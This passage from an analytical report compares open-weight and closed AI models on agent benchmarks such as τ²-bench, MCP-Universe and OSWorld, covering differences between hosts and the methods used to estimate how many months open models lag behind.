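In July 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 still trailed Claude Sonnet 4 by seven points on SWE-bench Verified. It also trailed a closed model on each of two tool-calling tests. It scored 66.1% on τ²-bench overall, just below Claude Opus 4 at 67.6%, and GPT-4.1 beat it on ACEBench. Moonshot's paper, *Kimi K2*, reports these scores but nevertheless describes the model as "substantially outperforming all baselines" on the two tests.

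| Model | Weights | τ²-bench retail (%) | τ²-bench airline (%) | τ²-bench telecom (%) | ACEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Open | 70.6 | 56.5 | 65.8 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Open | 69.1 | 39.0 | 32.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Open | 57.0 | 26.5 | 22.1 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 81.8 | 60.0 | 57.0 | 75.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 75.0 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 74.8 | 54.5 | 38.6 | 80.1 |
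| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 64.3 | 42.5 | 16.9 | 74.5 |

K2 came close to Opus 4 because of the telecom tasks, where the agent talks a customer through repairs. It led by nine points there but trailed by eleven in retail. Most of K2's gain over the earlier open models also came from telecom. Scores on ACEBench vary much less, and all seven models are within ten points of each other.

Moonshot ran every model without extended thinking and capped most answers at 8,192 tokens. This was a fair way to compare K2 with similar models, since K2 had no thinking mode. But the comparison left out closed models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, which were already available. It also left out the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the most direct test of whether a model writes a tool call correctly.

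### Real tools instead of simulated ones

*MCP-Universe* (August 2025), an outside test, connects models to working services such as Google Maps, Yahoo Finance and a web browser through the Model Context Protocol. Programs check the answers, and some programs look up the correct value at the time of the test because flight prices and weather change. *MCP-Universe* excludes any task that a model could consistently solve within five tries, so all the scores are low. Every model below except gpt-oss ran in the same simple harness.

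| Model | Weights | All tasks (%) | Financial analysis (%) | Web search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 43.7 | 67.5 | 45.5 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 33.3 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 29.4 | 55.0 | 21.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | Open | 24.7 | 50.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Open | 19.9 | 50.0 | 10.9 |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 19.1 | 47.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 18.2 | 40.0 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Open | 14.3 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
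| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 11.3 | 35.0 | 5.5 |

The comparison between K2 and Claude Sonnet 4 is the most useful because Sonnet 4 also ran without thinking on this test. K2 led Sonnet 4 by about seven points on τ²-bench, weighting the three domains by number of tasks, but trailed it by ten points on this test. K2 still matched GPT-4.1, so some of its skill carried over to real services, but its near-tie with Anthropic's models did not. GPT-5, which came out that month and reasons at length, scored more than twice as high as K2.

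The open models' low scores came mainly from wrong content, not bad formatting. DeepSeek-V3-0324 met the formatting requirements 97% of the time and GPT-5 only 89%. Models got the content wrong partly because they didn't know the tools. One Yahoo Finance tool, for example, returns a share price only if the start and end dates differ, but models kept entering the same date twice. Closed models had trouble with tools too. When the testers connected 94 tools, most of them irrelevant to the task, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map tasks fell from 22% to 11%. *MCP-Bench* (2025), which offers 250 tools, likewise found that even leading models struggled to pick the right ones and to plan long tasks.

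### Kimi K2 Thinking and long searches

K2 Thinking reasons between tool calls, which let Moonshot compare it with the best closed models in November 2025. It scored 60.2% on BrowseComp, a test of persistent web search. VentureBeat compared this with 54.9% for GPT-5, 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44.0% for MiniMax-M2, a Chinese open-weight model released weeks earlier. Human testers scored 29.2%.

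Moonshot measured K2 Thinking's score itself, under generous limits. According to the notes to its announcement on the Kimi website, the model could take up to 300 steps per question and use up to 24,000 reasoning tokens at each step. When the record of a search grew too long for the model to read, the harness hid all the earlier tool results. As in its coding comparison, Moonshot took many of its rivals' scores from other sources. The five-point lead over GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that K2 Thinking searches better, though it is much stronger evidence that an open model had reached the same range.

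Search tests can also be skewed if the agent finds the answers online. Moonshot noticed this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. K2 Thinking scored 51.3% when it could visit Hugging Face, where people share test data, and 44.9% when Moonshot blocked the site. Moonshot reported the lower figure. Epoch AI notes that testers have to keep adding to their lists of blocked sites, so two equally good models can get different scores because one tester's list is longer.

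Independent results for tool calling are more favourable to open models. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured K2 Thinking at 93% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the highest score it had recorded at the time, according to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*. GPT-5 Codex and MiniMax-M2 tied for second with 87%. On the company's broader index of agent work, K2 Thinking scored 67 points, against 68 for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Codex. The closed models ran with reasoning set to high, which avoids the main weakness of Moonshot's July comparison. By the end of 2025, open models had caught up on this kind of simulated customer service. The test is narrow, though, because the telecom tasks combine a limited number of small faults, and DeepSeek's ablation had shown that training with invented tools raises τ²-bench scores considerably.

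Moonshot doesn't say what share of K2 Thinking's sessions of 200 to 300 tool calls end in success.

### How errors add up

If each call succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the task needs all *n* calls to succeed, the chance of completing it is

*p*^*n*

An agent that is 99% reliable per call completes 13% of tasks that need 200 calls, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes 82%. For tasks that need 300 calls, the figures are 5% and 74%. Two models that look almost equally reliable on single calls can therefore have very different completion rates on long tasks.

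Most sessions are much shorter. Arena, a site that ranks agents by how they do on visitors' own tasks, counted about 16.5 tool calls per session in one week of 2026. Over that many calls, an agent that gets each call right 99% of the time has an 85% chance of making no errors, and one that does so 99.9% of the time has a 98% chance. But more than 3,400 sessions that week involved very long chains of calls, where the difference would matter a great deal.

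The formula assumes that one failed call ruins the task, whereas an agent can often read the error message and try again. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, each step ends well with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

With *p* at 99% and *r* at 90%, this comes to 99.9%, and the chance of completing 200 steps rises from 13% to 82%. If the agent repairs only half of its errors, the chance is 37%. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Arena measures error recovery by counting how many more commands an agent needs after a failed one before a command works, with an extra penalty for giving up.

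How much recovery helps depends on the type of error. A badly written call produces an error message, and a useless search wastes only one step. But if an agent refunds the wrong card, the shop's software returns an ordinary confirmation, so nothing prompts the agent to check for a mistake. In web research, one good page can make up for dozens of bad queries. K2 Thinking's long sessions are quite believable for that kind of work, but they are poor evidence that it could make 200 correct changes to a company's records.

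Errors are not always independent either. K2 tends to copy the format of earlier tool calls in a conversation, so one malformed call can lead to more, according to *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a free program for running models.

### The same weights at different hosts

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and the copies don't all work equally well. After complaints about K2's tool calls, Moonshot began sending the same 4,000 requests to each host and publishing the results as Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. One of its two measures is the share of tool calls whose contents fit the format the tool requires. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

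| Host or server software | Valid calls, K2 Thinking (%) | Valid calls, K2-0905 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fireworks | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SiliconFlow | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Novita AI | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| SGLang (free software) | 95.5 | 73.1 |
| vLLM (free software) | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| DeepInfra | 86.9 | 100.0 |
| Together | 84.6 | 72.0 |
| Chutes | 83.1 | 96.7 |

A host may handle tool calls perfectly for one model but poorly for a closely related one, as DeepInfra did. If a task needed 20 valid calls in a row, a model would complete about 82% of such tasks on a host with 99% valid calls, but only about 6% on a host with 87%. In practice fewer tasks fail, because a harness can report an invalid call to the model and let it retry.

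The other measure is whether a host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. It is an F1 score,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the host's tool-calling responses that matched one from Moonshot's service, and *R* is the share of Moonshot's that the host matched. Even Moonshot's service agrees with itself only 76% of the time on K2 Thinking, because the model's output is partly random, so Moonshot accepts anything above 73%. Some hosts fell well short. Chutes called tools 3,657 times where the official service did so 1,958 times. With K2-0905, every call from Groq was valid, but its F1 score was 69.5%, against an accepted minimum of 80%.

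Moonshot itself sells access to K2, and its service is correct by definition under the second measure. But it published the testing program and half of the requests, and others have found similar problems. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts, and every model's scores varied. It calls the host the biggest cause of variation in test results, especially for newly released models.

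### What goes wrong

In the first test described in the vLLM post, K2-0905 produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with almost 1,300 from Moonshot's service on the same requests. Most of the loss came from the chat template, a script that turns a conversation into the exact text format the model saw in training. For security reasons, vLLM ignored a setting it didn't recognise, and so left out the marker that prompts the model to begin its reply. K2 then continued in plain text instead of calling a tool. A second template fault inserted stray brackets wherever an earlier message was empty.

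The third fault was in the parser, the code that picks tool calls out of the model's text. It expected labels such as `functions.search:2` and discarded the call when K2 wrote `search:2`. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting the labels in the conversation before the model reads them.

After the template repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from writing the name of any unavailable tool. The official score of 100% is therefore partly due to software that does not come with the weights, and anyone who runs K2 without such a component gets a less reliable agent than Moonshot's service provides.

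Hosts also change the model or its settings, often to save money. They may round the weights to a lower precision than the developer intended, or cut off long answers. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores people reported for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each word. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax found that τ-bench scores differed by 23 percentage points between its own API and the standard one.

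Some of this has improved. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosts with copies of the models that it ran itself, and in August most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched its copy. Tool calling was still a problem for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 37% on Artificial Analysis' own servers and 22% at some hosts. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* explains that the test uses 500 Berkeley leaderboard tasks, selected to favour the hardest types, so neither score is comparable with the full leaderboard.

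### Do outside tests understate open models?

Hosting faults nearly always lower a score, and they affect open models much more than closed ones. Outside tests that use a third-party host may therefore understate open models' abilities and overstate their gap with closed models. This may have happened with METR's time horizon for K2 Thinking, which METR tested through Novita AI. Novita's copy fell just below Moonshot's minimum for agreement that November, and about one in 28 of its tool calls was invalid. A fault of that size might have made the model fail some long tasks, but it seems too small to explain a time horizon less than half of GPT-5's.

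Careful testers, including CAISI in 2026, check for such faults by reproducing a score the developer has published before they trust their own. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, August 2025) showed eight hosts of gpt-oss-120b tied at 93.3% on a mathematics test, with Amazon at 80.0%. A tester relying on that test would have cleared the eight tied hosts. But a mathematics test doesn't run the template and parser code that handles tool calls, so testers have to reproduce a result from agent work to rule out these faults.

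CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of K2 Thinking covered cyber tasks, software repair, knowledge and mathematics, so it doesn't show how good the model was at customer service or search. Testers with private tasks also can't use the developer's own service as a reference without sending the developer those tasks. Held-out tests are therefore especially vulnerable to hosting faults, unless the testers can afford to run the model themselves.

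### Reliability in 2026

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much a model's ranking now depends on whether a test requires one success or several. It ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index of agent work, behind only Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, according to Toloka, a data company that runs its own agent tests. Toloka's ranking uses 834 private business tasks and counts a task only if the agent gets it right in all five runs, a measure known in τ-bench as pass^5. K3 passed 33.4% of the tasks and ranked 19th of 40, behind the older GLM-5.2.

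When a task counted only if all five runs passed, K3 kept about half of its single-run success rate, which implies that it completes roughly two-thirds of tasks on a single attempt. If it were equally likely to fail on every task, it would pass all five runs only about 13% of the time. The actual figure is about a third, so K3 must be dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. A business could safely use it for the dependable tasks, provided it had tested which ones they were.

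Open models do worst where tool use requires professional knowledge. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of a detailed rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.2%, GLM-5.3 0.4% and Kimi K3 none. Some closed models also did badly, including Gemini 3.8 Flash at 0.8%. But all the high scores came from closed models, as one would expect from Lambert's argument about newer kinds of work.

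## Computer use through the screen

Much everyday software gives an agent no tools to call. To edit a slide or fill in an old web form, the agent has to look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard. By the end of 2025 open models had caught up with closed ones on simulated customer service, but the best-known ones, including Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5, could read only text. To take a screen-based test such as OSWorld, they would have needed a text description of every screenshot or a second model that could process images. The 2025 open-weight scores on such tests therefore come from other models, most of them much smaller.

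### Seeing, clicking and keeping track

At each step the agent receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a click or some typing. It has to recognise what is on the screen, including which window is active and whether its last action worked. It also has to turn an intention such as "close this window" into an exact position, which researchers call grounding. ByteDance's UI-TARS 1.5, for example, gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, according to *CutVerse* (2026), a test of media-editing agents. Its commands look roughly like this:

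```
click(point='500 250')
```

On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, this puts the pointer 960 pixels across and 270 down. A model aiming at the centre of a button 24 pixels wide can be off by only 12 pixels to either side, about 0.6% of the screen's width. A malformed tool call usually produces an error message, whereas a misplaced click may do nothing or press something else. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model can use your computer*, Anthropic spent a lot of time training the model to count pixels because it otherwise struggled with mouse commands.

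Long tasks also strain the agent's memory, since screenshots take up a lot of its input. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a platform for training and testing such agents, ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with at most four recent screenshots, so the models had to rely on the text record for anything they saw earlier.

### OSWorld scores, 2024–2025

People completed about 72% of the tasks in *OSWorld*, while the best model in the original paper completed 12%. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 14.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. When allowed more steps per task, Claude reached 22.0%.

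These scores can't be compared directly with later ones, because the test changed in July 2025. XLANG Lab, the research group at the University of Hong Kong that made the test, had collected about 300 reports of faults. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes websites that had changed or begun to block bots, and graders that rejected valid answers. In one task the agent had to double-space two paragraphs, and the grader didn't allow for both ways of treating the empty line between them. XLANG Lab fixed the faults, named the new version OSWorld-Verified and began running submitted agents itself.

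The table gives results from those official runs, as copied in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Every entry is a single model that acts only through the screen.

| Release or first listing | Model | Weights | 15 steps (%) | 50 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 4.4 | – | 5.0 |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | Open | 24.0 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
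| January 2025 | OpenAI Computer-Using Agent | Closed | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| July 2025 | OpenCUA-32B | Open | 29.7 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| October 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | Open | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |

The first open models to do well were specialists. UI-TARS scored more than five times as high as Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of the same size. General models then improved quickly, and Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists the large Qwen3-VL-235B at 38.1%. Z.ai's vision model GLM-4.5V has no entry among the official runs.

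Sonnet 4.5's lead over OpenCUA-72B grew from 3.9 points to 17.9 when the step limit rose from 15 to 100, because OpenCUA gained almost nothing after the fiftieth step. This suggests that the open model's main weakness was in using extra steps to recover from errors and finish longer tasks, rather than in finding the right button. The 17.9-point gap was about three times the gap on SWE-bench Verified that autumn, so open models were further behind on screen work than on software repair.

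Some higher scores from 2025 don't belong in this comparison. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 reached 53.1% in October, but only the first UI-TARS models and a 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS 1.5 have downloadable weights. Yutori links only to a paper for UI-TARS-2, and UI-TARS 1.5 was the newest version Zhou and colleagues included when they tested open computer-use models a year later.

Other high scores came from systems with several parts, in which one model typically plans and another finds where to click, a task called grounding. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone but 51.0% with Jedi-7B, a small model trained for grounding. Alone, o3 had often planned the right action but failed to carry it out. Agent S3, a system built around GPT-5, scored 62.6% with one attempt at each task and 69.9% when it made ten attempts and chose one. Comparing such a system with a single open model would measure the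 effect of the extra software as well as the difference between the models.

### Training on recorded demonstrations

OpenCUA is the best-documented open recipe for computer use. Its developers, from the University of Hong Kong, Moonshot and elsewhere, built a tool that recorded people's screens and actions as they worked on their own computers. The resulting dataset, AgentNet, covers three operating systems and more than 200 applications and websites, according to XLANG Lab. Zhou and colleagues later converted 22,336 of its recordings for their own platform.

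Software splits each recording into pairs of a screenshot and the action the person took next. Because a recording shows what someone did but not why, the pipeline adds written reasoning, including reflection on whether earlier steps worked. A recording of someone formatting a slide might yield a screenshot with the title selected, a note that the bold button will now affect the title, and a click on that button. The model learns to produce the note and the click from the task and the screenshot.

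ByteDance also trained UI-TARS to understand screens before acting on them. In one type of training example (*UI-TARS*, 2025), the model sees two consecutive screenshots and has to describe what changed and what the user probably did in between. An agent needs the same skill to notice that a click has missed.

XLANG Lab concluded in July 2025 that the leading models owed their success mainly to large amounts of human demonstration data, which is expensive to expand. *OpenCUA* (2025) acknowledges that more recordings require more people, that annotators may not know the best way to do a task, and that the dataset leaves out anyone unwilling to share their screen. Data for text-based agents was easier to get, because GitHub already held thousands of bugs with tested fixes.

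By 2026 a strong model could replace the human demonstrators. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 5,000 examples from GPT-5.5's successful attempts at desktop tasks. Its score on their copy of OSWorld rose from 22.6% to 44.8%, close to the official result of OpenCUA-72B, which is 18 times larger. Examples from an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, raised the score only to 35.4%. Most of the advantage of GPT-5.5's examples came from the reasoning it wrote at each step. The test used the same applications as the training, so the gain may not extend to unfamiliar software.

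### Kimi K2.5: adding sight to a text model

Moonshot built Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, from Kimi K2, so it gives the most direct evidence on whether skill at text-based work carries over to the screen. The company continued K2's training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, including screenshots of operating systems. In trials with a fixed amount of data, mixing in a small share of images from the start worked slightly better for both vision and text than adding a large share near the end.

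Moonshot then fine-tuned K2.5 using only text examples. The model learned to handle images by writing Python code, for instance to measure an object by counting pixels. This was enough to get it to start using tools on visual problems. In preliminary experiments, adding visual examples gave much worse results, possibly because good ones were scarce. During the reinforcement learning that followed, on tasks that required pointing at something in an image, the model received a higher reward the closer its answer was to the target.

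*Kimi K2.5* reports that K2.5 scored 63.3% on OSWorld-Verified, 3 points below Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 points above Qwen3-VL-235B. XLANG Lab's official run gave K2.5 the same score. In Moonshot's own test, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6%, far below the older o3, probably because of the test set-up.

This result supports the view that progress in catching up on text tasks carried over to computer use once the model could process images. It isn't conclusive, because Moonshot did not publish an OSWorld score for a version without K2's agent training. K2.5 may have gained as much from the screenshots and the visual reinforcement learning as from that agent training.

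K2.5 passed 60% at most 124 days, or about four months, after Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first single model limited to 100 steps to do so in the official runs. This lag is measured from 29 September 2025, the date in Claude Sonnet 4.5's model name, to 31 January 2026, the date of K2.5's run. Systems with several parts passed 60% earlier, on 4 August 2025, when CoACT-1 scored 60.8% with up to 150 steps. Measured from then, the lag was 180 days.

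### Longer and less familiar tasks in 2026

Open models soon passed the human score on OSWorld-Verified. Kimi K2.6 reached 73.1% in April 2026, and MiniMax M3, another Chinese open-weight model, reached 75.2% in June. As of August, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 86.0%. The gap between open and closed models is much wider on newer tests.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent claims travel expenses through an outdated portal. It has to follow a written policy, match receipts to bank charges, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Each task has an average of 27 checks, so an agent can earn partial credit.

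Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built another outside test, *OSWorld-Pro*, at the chip company NVIDIA. Each of its 305 tasks is a chain of smaller goals, and an agent's score is the share of tasks in which it completes every feasible goal. A GPT-5.6 model grades the runs and agreed with human annotators on 94% of the goals.

The table combines these results with scores from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which mixes official and other reported results.

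| Model | Weights | OSWorld-Verified (%) | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit (%) | OSWorld-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 83.4 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 72.1 | 41.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | – | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | 75.2 | 22.3 | 28.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 73.1 | 22.1 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | 58.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | Open | – | – | 55.1 |

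Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provide the most useful comparison between an open and a closed model. They were a point apart on OSWorld-Verified, but Sonnet earned nearly twice as much credit on OSWorld 2.0, where both were limited to 500 steps with one action per step. Sonnet fully completed 8.3% of the tasks, and K2.6 completed 4.6%. As with PortBench in coding, the gap was wider on new tasks than on the public test.

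OSWorld's tasks are public, so developers can easily train on similar ones. Zhou and colleagues made 707 such tasks by changing the requests in real OSWorld tasks while keeping the files. They advise against training on them, because a model would overfit to the test. Nobody has shown that Moonshot or MiniMax trained on similar tasks, and the length of the new tasks alone could explain much of the drop.

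*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents forgot conditions, missed new information, guessed instead of asking, and skipped the final check, but seldom failed at basic clicking or coding. Strong agents also avoided much of the clicking. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to services, and the rest on the screen. Skill at text-based work therefore helps an agent use a desktop even if its vision does not improve.

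Wang and colleagues found, though, that clicking was a serious problem for two of the open models. Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks and 42% of Kimi K3's moved the task forward, compared with at least 83% for every closed model. M3 repeatedly missed the button that closes a window. The harness may have misread M3's coordinates, since it seems unlikely that a model that clicks so badly could score 75% on OSWorld-Verified. Not all open models have this weakness, since 83% of the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B's clicks were useful.

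Unfamiliar desktops caused more trouble than unusual applications. Most training takes place on Ubuntu with its standard interface, but some OSWorld-Pro tasks use other versions of Linux. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed 33% of those tasks, half its rate on tasks with unusual applications. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 81% to 75%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unfamiliar desktops. Claude Sonnet 5 fell 21 points, so some closed models have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

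Small open models can complete very few long computer-use tasks so far. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 59.2% on OSWorld, about 20 points below Claude Opus 5, but only 2.4% on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.1, where Opus 5 scored 63.1%. Qwen ran without extended reasoning, and turning it on lowered the 2.4% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5, by contrast, scored 38.6% with extended reasoning and 5.8% without it.

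Kimi K3's 58.3% on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that the largest open models are catching up on computer use too. The score is more than two and a half times that of K2.6, released three months earlier, and higher than June's top score of 54.8%. It needs confirmation, because the official leaderboard last changed before K3 came out and Moonshot AI gave no OSWorld score at the launch.

Alibaba has kept its strongest vision model closed. Qwen3.8-Max leads the OSWorld results collected by Steel.dev, based on a score Alibaba reported itself, but the related open weights handle only text.

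## How many months behind: the methods and their answers

Kimi K2.5 was either 124 or 180 days behind on OSWorld-Verified, depending on which closed system started the clock. Estimates of the lag in general vary for the same reason and for several others. Take o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 reached its scores on several tests 4.3 months later. On the set of reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues combined, R1 fell 12.1 points short, and open models drew level only after 8.5 months, with the R1-0528 update. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models had still not caught up with the o1 models after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

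All three figures can be right, because they come from different tests and different rules for what counts as catching up.

### Counting from one release to the next

Ihle (2026), who runs WeirdML, measured the gap on 17 tests as the time between model releases. On most of the tests, Ihle set a threshold at every 5 percentage points and counted the months from the release of the first closed model to cross it to the release of the first open one. For example, R1 was released on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, which is 4.3 months at 30.4 days to the month. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one test, the pair counts only once.

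The study collected about 110 intervals of this kind. In May 2026, open-weight models lagged closed models by four to six months on tests with public tasks and by eight to ten months on tests with private tasks.

The method assumes that testers ran every model that might have crossed a threshold first, which they rarely do. The lag would look too long if they skipped R1 and ran only a later open model, and too short if they skipped an early closed model. Ihle's study used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge each case and dropped thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the answer. People then overruled some of these judgements, always to keep a case that Claude had rejected. A smaller bias remains because the first model over a threshold has often had a lucky run, and most testers run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of one.

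Raschka counts in much the same way but uses a single scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. When an open model's weights come out, he looks for the first closed model that had scored at least as high. R1 was 130 days behind by this count too. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, but 93 days behind on 3 December. Its score was 337 on both dates, and the date Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level was also the same. The best open model's lag grows by a day each day until a better one appears, so a figure taken at release always shows the lag at its smallest.

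### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability, each test's difficulty, and how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. This lets Epoch compare models that were evaluated on different tests.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. An open model counted as having caught up if its score was statistically indistinguishable from the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so it counted as having caught up about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. The lag varied a great deal. Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Epoch AI probably overestimated the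 most recent gap, because it didn't yet have enough results to score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind closed ones on average. This time it took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, with no allowance for statistical noise.

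The increase from three months to four is poor evidence that open models fell further behind. Four months is well within the October estimate's interval, the procedure changed, and one figure is an average over almost three years while the other is an average over five months.

Even with agreed scores, the lag depends on which closed model it is counted from, because an open model rarely matches an older model's score exactly. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5. The lag is 256 days (8.4 months) counting from GPT-5, which K2.6 had overtaken, or 153 days (5.0 months) counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which was still ahead.

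Raschka counts from the first closed model that matched or beat the open one, and Epoch AI does nearly the same. Cloutier and colleagues count from a closed model that the open one has overtaken. This choice accounts for part of the difference between their answers. The forum and newsletter writer scaling01 gives a range from one count to the other, which is more honest than giving only one.

### CAISI's model of ability and difficulty

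CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question. The chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of success is one half. The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability.

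CAISI reports a model's ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies its odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 has roughly fourteen times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the ratio could be from about 11 to 18.

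CAISI converts points into months by finding older models of similar ability. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6, but V4 Pro scored 199 points lower on CAISI's scale, which means Opus 4.6 had about three times its odds of solving a task.

CAISI's software tests account for some of this, above all PortBench. The results in the other areas differ widely:

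| Area | Test | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
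| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, so someone who tested only those subjects would have ranked it ahead.

The choice and weighting of tests are therefore easy to criticise. CAISI weighted its five areas equally, so abstract reasoning, for which it lists only ARC-AGI-2, counted as much as all of mathematics. Lambert had named ARC-AGI-2 as a weak spot four days before V4 Pro came out. CAISI also published a chart that shows DeepSeek's chosen tests beside a selection of CAISI's own on which V4 Pro trails. Brand's complaint about each side's favourite tests could apply to both halves of that chart.

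CAISI responds that it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select tests based on results. This is a good answer to the charge of picking tests after the fact, but it doesn't settle whether the suite was balanced. A tester can fix a list in advance and still favor tasks that open models are known to do poorly on. The suite also omits simulated customer service, where open models had caught up by the end of 2025, and computer use, where they had not.

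The six-month lag that CAISI found for GLM-5.2 was two months shorter than its estimate from a few weeks earlier, but the two estimates used different tests. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits. Dropping ARC-AGI-2, on which Chinese models did badly, would have shortened the lag even if the models had not improved.

CAISI's charts also compare American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones. This probably matters little, because Ihle's study found almost the same results from July 2024 onwards with only Chinese open models as with all open models.

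### A small gap on a nearly solved test

The fourteenfold ratio also shows why a gap in percentage points can mislead. Suppose the difference in ability between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro stays exactly the same and only the difficulty of the task changes:

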